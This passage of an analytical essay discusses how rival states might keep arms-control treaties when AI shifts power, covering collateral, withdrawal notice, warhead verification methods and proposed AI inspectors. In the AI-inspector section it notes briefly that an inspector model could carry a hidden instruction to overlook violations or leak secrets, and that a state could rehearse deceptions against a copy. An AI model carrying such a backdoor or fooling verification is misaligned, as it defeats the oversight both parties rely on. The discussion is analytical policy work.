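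The three-period example also showed why the lagging state should not make its concessions up front. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, found a similar pattern in a series of agreements between one party that can commit to the current agreement and another that can break it. In every efficient series, the party that can break the agreement ends up with the best terms available to it.

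### Vulnerability as a pledge

Schelling suggested that the United States could guarantee it would never launch a surprise attack by sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the previous one left. But he also saw that the children would not have to move. Mutual deterrence is in this sense already an exchange of all conceivable hostages, because a country without defences against nuclear missiles has made hostages of its whole population.

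Limits on missile defence can therefore serve as collateral, because they leave the stronger state exposed to the lagging state's missiles. The lagging state doesn't need a panel's permission to act. The collateral keeps its value as the stronger state grows richer, since a richer country has more to lose from a nuclear attack. It is also hard to take back quickly, because a useful defence would take years to build, whereas money in a bank account could be seized within hours.

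The pledge achieves nothing, however, if the leading state can find every launcher and submarine. The new danger is that a false alarm or an unauthorised launch could kill millions of people. The leading state would also be exposed to countries, such as North Korea, that had promised nothing in return.

A state can also bind itself by destroying the means to break its promise. Schelling notes that two countries wanting to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless. A leading state could similarly dismantle its interceptor factories. Rebuilding them would take time, but better AI would shorten that time.

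### Notice before leaving

Most of these devices punish a state for breaking a treaty, but a withdrawal clause lets it leave openly. *Efficient Breach of International Agreements* (Morrison, 1994) starts from the economic argument that a party should be free to break an agreement when it would gain more by doing so than compliance would cost it. The argument is sensible for many trade disputes, where the party that leaves can compensate the other, but it is less convincing when leaving could deprive the other state of its nuclear deterrent. Even so, a legal way out might make secret cheating less attractive, provided it gives the lagging state enough time to protect itself.

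The notice period for withdrawal should depend on how fast each side can build. Suppose the lagging state needs four years to build enough new launchers, and the leading state needs three years after the treaty ends to build a defence. One year's notice would be enough. If AI cuts the leading state's building time to one year, the treaty needs three years' notice. The six months' notice the United States gave before leaving the ABM Treaty would be too short in both cases.

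A notice period doesn't require anyone to hold collateral, and it is usually easy to tell whether a state has formally announced its withdrawal. But the leading state might start building in secret on the day it gives notice, or earlier. Once it has decided to leave, it also has fewer future benefits to lose by cheating. In the example at the start of this section, the treaty's future savings were worth 9, enough to outweigh a gain of 5 from breaking it. With only three years left, those savings are worth about 2.4, so the state would do better to cheat at once. Any collateral should therefore stay in place until the notice period ends.

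Notice can also provoke the war the treaty was meant to prevent. It gives the lagging state a date after which it expects to be weaker, and by Powell's reasoning that state would attack before then if the expected loss of power were large enough. Phasing out the limits would be safer than ending them all on one day.

### Whether a strong state can escape

One objection is that any state powerful enough to need these constraints could also escape them. It could threaten the bank, hack the vault or wait until the escrowed designs were obsolete. Pimpale concedes much of this, writing that even after a treaty "the leading nation still holds all of the cards".

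The objection is strongest against money and technology, which the leading state can seize or outgrow, and weaker against limits that would take years to reverse. Seizing its own collateral would also warn the lagging state that it intended to break the treaty. If the leading state still had to build its satellites and interceptors, the lagging state could use the warning to disperse its launchers and build more. Collateral can therefore be useful even when the leading state can take it back, but only while the lagging state can still respond effectively.

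For this reason the lagging state should not give up its retaliatory force in exchange for collateral. Baliga and Sjöström describe how peace deals in civil wars often fail because the rebels have to disarm, which leaves them at the government's mercy. States, unlike rebels, can keep their armies when they make peace.

The two states would find it easiest to agree on collateral before either knows which of them will lead. In the three-period example where war now costs each state 2, the leading state expected 2.1 without a treaty and the lagging state at most 0.9. If each thinks it equally likely to end up in either position, it expects no more than 1.5, and an even split would give it 1.5 for certain. Any saving on arms would make the split better for both. Since both states would put up collateral, neither could complain, as the British did in 1748, that the terms were one-sided. The American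 lead already makes the two positions somewhat unequal. The collateral would have to be in place before either state was clearly ahead, because that state would then have a reason to refuse.

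## Inspection that protects military secrets

Collateral deters only the violations that the other side can detect. Satellites will miss some violations, and the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe makes states reluctant to admit inspectors who would see more. States would accept inspections more readily if they reliably showed whether a state was complying and revealed nothing else. Physicists and engineers have worked on such inspections for decades, mainly for nuclear warheads, and Pimpale proposes using AI to extend them to other military secrets.

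A perfect warhead check would clear every real warhead, raise an alarm at every fake and reveal nothing else (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*). The owner has a motive to submit fakes for dismantlement so that it can keep its real warheads. The inspector has a motive to learn the design, which might expose a warhead's weaknesses. Each side therefore has to assume the other may tamper with the equipment.

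### What inspectors have used so far

Treaties have so far allowed only simple measurements. Inspectors enforcing the INF Treaty had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They used a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

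New START also permitted neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedures. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination, and stored it between visits. Inspectors then checked that the counter responded to a radioactive source, but hardly tested its software for tampering. How an inspector can be sure that nobody has altered a more complex device remains an open problem.

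No state has yet tried to confirm under a treaty that another has dismantled its warheads. Doing so would require measuring the warheads themselves, which the following methods are meant to do.

### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that measures an object but keeps the measurements secret, showing the inspector only whether the object passed. It might, for example, measure how much plutonium the object contains and what kind, compare both with agreed thresholds, and turn on a green or red light.

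But both sides have to trust the box. An inspector could have hidden a circuit in it that records the data, and an owner could have rigged it to turn green for a fake. The thresholds themselves may reveal something about the warhead's design, and an object could meet all of them without being a warhead.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes an information barrier intended to be simple enough to check. A modern chip has millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so nobody can confirm that it contains nothing extra. The barrier instead uses about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each roughly a centimetre across, and no software. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal.

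The device sends neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within two short time windows. Neutrons in the first window have an energy that uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, tends to absorb. Neutrons in the second window have an energy it tends not to absorb, so the ratio of the two counts indicates how much uranium-235 is present. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which served as the fake. Chance alone would produce such a difference about once in a billion tries.

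That result comes from two days when the neutron source was stable. On other occasions its output varied by more than 15 per cent within a day. Kowitt's team has not yet tested plutonium, realistic warhead shapes or fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

The owner can also ask the inspector for several copies of a device and take apart all but two, as *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests. If the inspector has doctored two copies out of ten, the chance that both are left intact is 1 in 45. A single doctored copy would have a 1 in 5 chance of being left intact, but its readings might then differ from the other intact copy's.

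### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Zero-knowledge checks, an idea from cryptography, prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a ring-shaped tunnel that has a locked door at the far end, which opens with a password. A person who claims to know the password enters by the left or right branch, unseen, and a checker then calls out which branch to return by. Someone without the password can comply only half the time, so the chance of complying 16 times in a row is 1 in 65,536. Repeating the test therefore convinces the checker without revealing the password.

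A physical version by Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, sends neutrons through an object into tubes of gel, where each detected neutron leaves a bubble. A normal neutron image would reveal the design, so the owner adds bubbles to the tubes beforehand. Suppose an empty beam would produce 1,200 bubbles in a tube, and the beam behind a genuine warhead 700. The owner puts in 500 first. A matching warhead then brings every tube to about 1,200, the same as if nothing had been in the beam, while a fake leaves an uneven pattern. An inspection would go as follows:

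1. The inspector selects a reference warhead, for instance from a missile on active duty.
2. The owner prepares one set of tubes for each warhead, out of the inspector's sight.
3. The inspector chooses the viewing angle and decides at random which set of tubes goes behind which warhead.
4. Both sides monitor the neutron beam and count the bubbles afterwards.

The random choice makes it hard for the owner to pair a fake with tubes prepared to match it. Suppose the owner submits nine fakes for comparison with the reference warhead, along with nine sets of tubes that match the fakes and one honest set. The fraud succeeds if the honest set ends up behind the reference warhead, which has a 10 per cent chance. If the test also misses 10 per cent of mismatches, the total chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second independent round would cut it to under 4 per cent.

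Philippe and colleagues tried the method on aluminium and steel blocks. An identical arrangement passed. The test easily detected a mirror image, an extra steel block and a missing one. Replacing a single steel block with aluminium produced a deviation that would occur by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time, so an inspector would probably want to repeat the test.

Fast-neutron measurements do not separate isotopes well, so a carefully chosen substitute might pass. In their 2017 experiment, Vavrek and colleagues dealt with this by using gamma rays that particular isotopes absorb. After passing through the object, the rays hit a foil whose thickness only the owner knows, so the inspector can compare two objects but cannot easily work out what either contains. The foil hides most of the useful information, but not all of it. Replacing all the uranium with lead changed the signal by 7.9 to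 10.7 standard deviations, and replacing half changed it by 4.6. A genuine object differed from the reference by 1.7, below the alarm threshold of 3. Real warheads are thicker, but the team estimated that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would need 15 minutes to five hours per view.

*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials of a neutron imaging system. The rate of alarms for mismatched objects agreed with the researchers' model.

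All these comparisons depend on the reference warhead being genuine, and each covers only one design. Lyu's team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy would replace the reference with a neural network. A plastic wall with 400 holes, some filled in a secret pattern, scrambles the neutrons on their way to the detectors. The network learns from simulated examples to tell whether the object behind the wall contains enough weapons-grade uranium for a chain reaction. The two governments would train it together and seal it before the inspection.

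In simulations, the network could detect fake warheads whose uranium was less enriched or that were missing 4 of their 12 kilograms. It also classified loose uranium of the right mass and enrichment as a warhead. Lyu and colleagues present this as evidence that the network does not depend on secret design details, but it also means that a state could hand over lumps of uranium and keep the rest of the weapon. This would matter more in a treaty that counts warheads than in one that reduces weapons material.

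The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the project still had to convince Chinese military leaders that the system would not leak secrets and persuade other countries to adopt it.

### Managed access and sealed lists

These measurements protect a warhead's design. Protecting the locations of launchers requires different methods.

Under managed access, the host lets inspectors into a site but controls what they see. Staff may cover equipment, switch off computers or let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random. The inspections can be simple. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspectors who count objects, measure them with tape measures and tip cans of nuclear material to test their weight. The United States and the Soviet Union also set quotas for visits.

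A cover that hides a military secret can also hide a violation. A treaty can reduce this problem by letting inspectors look inside any container large enough to hold a banned missile, but not inside smaller ones. This rule works for missiles because they are big, so it would not help with a computer program.

Cryptography could let a state declare its launchers without publishing a list of targets. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a method for tracking warheads. The owner converts each warhead's record into a short code that nobody can turn back into the record, and gives the other side all the codes. If an inspector later asks for one record, the owner reveals it, and the inspector checks that it produces the same code. The proposal combines an American and a Russian standard for making the codes, so that neither government has to rely on the other's.

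If the lagging state submits 100 sealed launcher records and ten are false, an inspector who opens ten at random has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The other 90 locations stay secret, and the state can then move the launchers whose locations the inspector has seen. But even opening every record would not reveal a launcher that the state had left off the list.

### AI inspectors that forget

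Pimpale proposes using AI as the inspector because a state with much better AI could hide more violations. The AI could look through a state's most sensitive sites and files, report whether they contain evidence of a secret build-up, and then have its memory erased, which isn't possible with a human inspector. Pimpale thinks the AI would at first need help from human inspectors. The lagging state would send them, and the leading state would supervise them closely to prevent leaks.

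For this to work, both states must trust the model. It could contain a hidden instruction to ignore certain violations or leak secrets through its report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that rivals could jointly build an AI to evaluate each other's models, but notes that this AI would have to be competent, trustworthy and resistant to attack. Joint training is plausible for Lyu's network, which only has to recognise patterns of neutrons. It is much harder for a general model that can read engineering files, because nobody can fully check what one has learned. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for examining neural networks' internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

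The hardware is a more basic obstacle. Kowitt's team gave up digital electronics, even for a device that only counts neutrons, because neither side could confirm what a modern chip does. A capable AI needs many of the most complex chips made. Taking apart spare copies of these chips would help little if the examiners could not see the smallest components.

Erasing the machine's data is the easiest part to solve, provided that the machine never leaves the inspected state. The host could cut the machine's outside connections before the visit and destroy it afterwards, rather than trust a command to delete files. However, the other state could then no longer examine the machine for signs of tampering by the host. The two sides could seal an identical copy before the visit and examine that instead, but this would not reveal changes made to the original during the inspection.

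An AI inspector's answers can reveal military secrets even if the inspector is later erased. If a country can freely choose what to ask, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to locate a launcher among 1,024 squares on a map. A treaty therefore has to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone may ask them.

Finally, the inspector's conclusion depends on what the host shows it. A state could prepare false design files, test results and factory records, and AI would make it easier to keep thousands of them consistent. A warhead check avoids some of this problem because neutrons pass through the object itself. An AI inspector would similarly need to examine physical evidence, for example with sensors that it controlled and the right to choose rooms or machines at random. If its memory is erased, it also cannot notice a year later that a document has changed, unless the host keeps a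 sealed copy for comparison.

### Who would build the inspector

Pimpale would use the leading state's AI for verification, since that state wants the treaty when it signs. But if the leading state later stopped wanting the treaty, it would control the AI meant to detect its violations. The lagging state could build the inspecting AI instead, but a weaker model might miss what a better AI had hidden. The leading state would also want to examine that model before letting it in, and could then test deceptions on a copy until it found one that worked.

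A joint inspector would have to be simple enough for the weaker partner to understand, which favours narrow devices over general AI. As the gap between the partners widens, physical measurements also remain more reliable than checks on records or software. An advanced AI might design a better fake warhead, but it cannot change which neutrons uranium-235 absorbs. It could much more easily falsify records or conceal what a program does.

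Better AI may also help inspectors. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) treats the spread of nuclear weapons as a technological race between detection and concealment. But more powerful analysis also extracts more secrets from the same inspection. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a state which hands over data has to consider what its rival could use future systems to infer from stored copies. A few harmless-looking reports on computer use, combined with satellite images and records of power consumption, might show how quickly the state could mobilise. An inspected state might therefore offer less data to a rival with better AI, even if that AI made violations easier to detect.

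### Negotiators who know both sides' secrets

Pimpale suggests a similar arrangement for negotiations. AI negotiators could learn both states' hidden capabilities, work out a deal and then forget what they had learned. If governments did not trust AI alone, human negotiators could do the job, and the leading state could then monitor them indefinitely to stop them from passing on the secrets.

The terms of a deal can reveal a military secret. In the earlier submarine example, a negotiator who split the difference would give the leading state 0.85 of the territory if that state could track its rival's submarines and 0.5 if it could not. A lagging state that saw 0.85 would know that its submarines were in danger. It would not learn how the tracking worked, but it would start trying to find out.

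A fixed share of 0.7 would reveal nothing, because the leading state would accept it either way. But the lagging state would agree only if it already thought tracking was likely, and the negotiators could not tell that state whether it was right without revealing the secret.

Human negotiators' loyalty would be in doubt. The lagging state would have to accept painful terms on the word of people who lived under its rival's control and could never explain their reasons. The leading state could threaten or bribe them, and might learn the lagging state's secrets from them.

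### Three inspections or seven

Most of these methods confirm something about an object that a state has declared. Finding out whether the state has hidden others is harder, as negotiations on banning nuclear tests showed in early 1963. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections also created opportunities for spying.

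Suppose that 20 suspicious tremors occur each year and that a visit always shows whether one was a test. The chance of catching at least one test depends on how many there were:

| Secret tests among 20 tremors | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Three inspections might be enough for a government that worries only about a large test programme, but seven would not satisfy one that worries about a single test, because 13 tremors would remain unexplained even if all seven inspections found nothing. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical calculations. The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

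Opponents of a ban could always point to another way of cheating. For example, an explosion in a large enough underground cavity produces weaker tremors. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheater depended on the rock, the construction work and other signs of the test. Opponents could assume the conditions that best suited a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the work would be to hide.

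A right to inspect undeclared sites does not solve the problem if states don't use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has taken place. A lagging state might hesitate to demand one because a mistaken accusation could use up its quota of inspections or reveal how it had chosen the site.

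Daley argues that AI could make such disputes worse. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic critics use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. He proposes that states test, before an agreement, exactly what each monitoring method reveals beyond compliance, and let the inspected state see what inspectors collected and kept. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods later used for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but its work took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

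### When the sensor's power is in its software

Suppose a treaty lets the leading state keep radar satellites for mapping floods but bans software that finds missile trucks. Inspectors could check a declared program roughly as they would compare warheads. The two states would approve one version and record a short code calculated from it. Any later change to the program would change the code, so inspectors could confirm, without reading the program, that it is still the approved version.

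Approving the first version of the program is harder. The two states could test it on images of mock launchers and accept it if it missed most of them. This way, the lagging state would not have to reveal its real decoys. But a program that misses mock launchers might still find real ones, and the leading state could train it to fail the test.

The leading state could also run another program elsewhere. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from prohibited ones. Inspectors of a uranium plant, by contrast, can measure how enriched the material is.

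Cryptography can prove which model produced a result, but so far it is very slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a 2024 method that took 803 seconds to verify one token, a word or part of a word, from a small language model. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take more than nine days. Repeating a random sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust takes less computation. Either method shows what happened on the declared computers, but a country could copy an archive of radar images to computers that the inspectors don't know about.

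Regular visits to data centres could begin now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they require a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest auditing it discusses is not yet feasible and includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. Image analysis may need far fewer chips than training a leading AI model, so a hidden site doing this work would be harder to find.

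It may be better to apply the limit as Kowitt's circuit does, by discarding unwanted signals before anything can record them. A cap on the antennas of radar satellites would have a similar effect if it kept their images too coarse to show a truck. Inspectors could examine the antenna on the ground, with the rest of the spacecraft covered, and seal it until launch. They would still have to ensure that software could not combine many coarse images into a sharper one.
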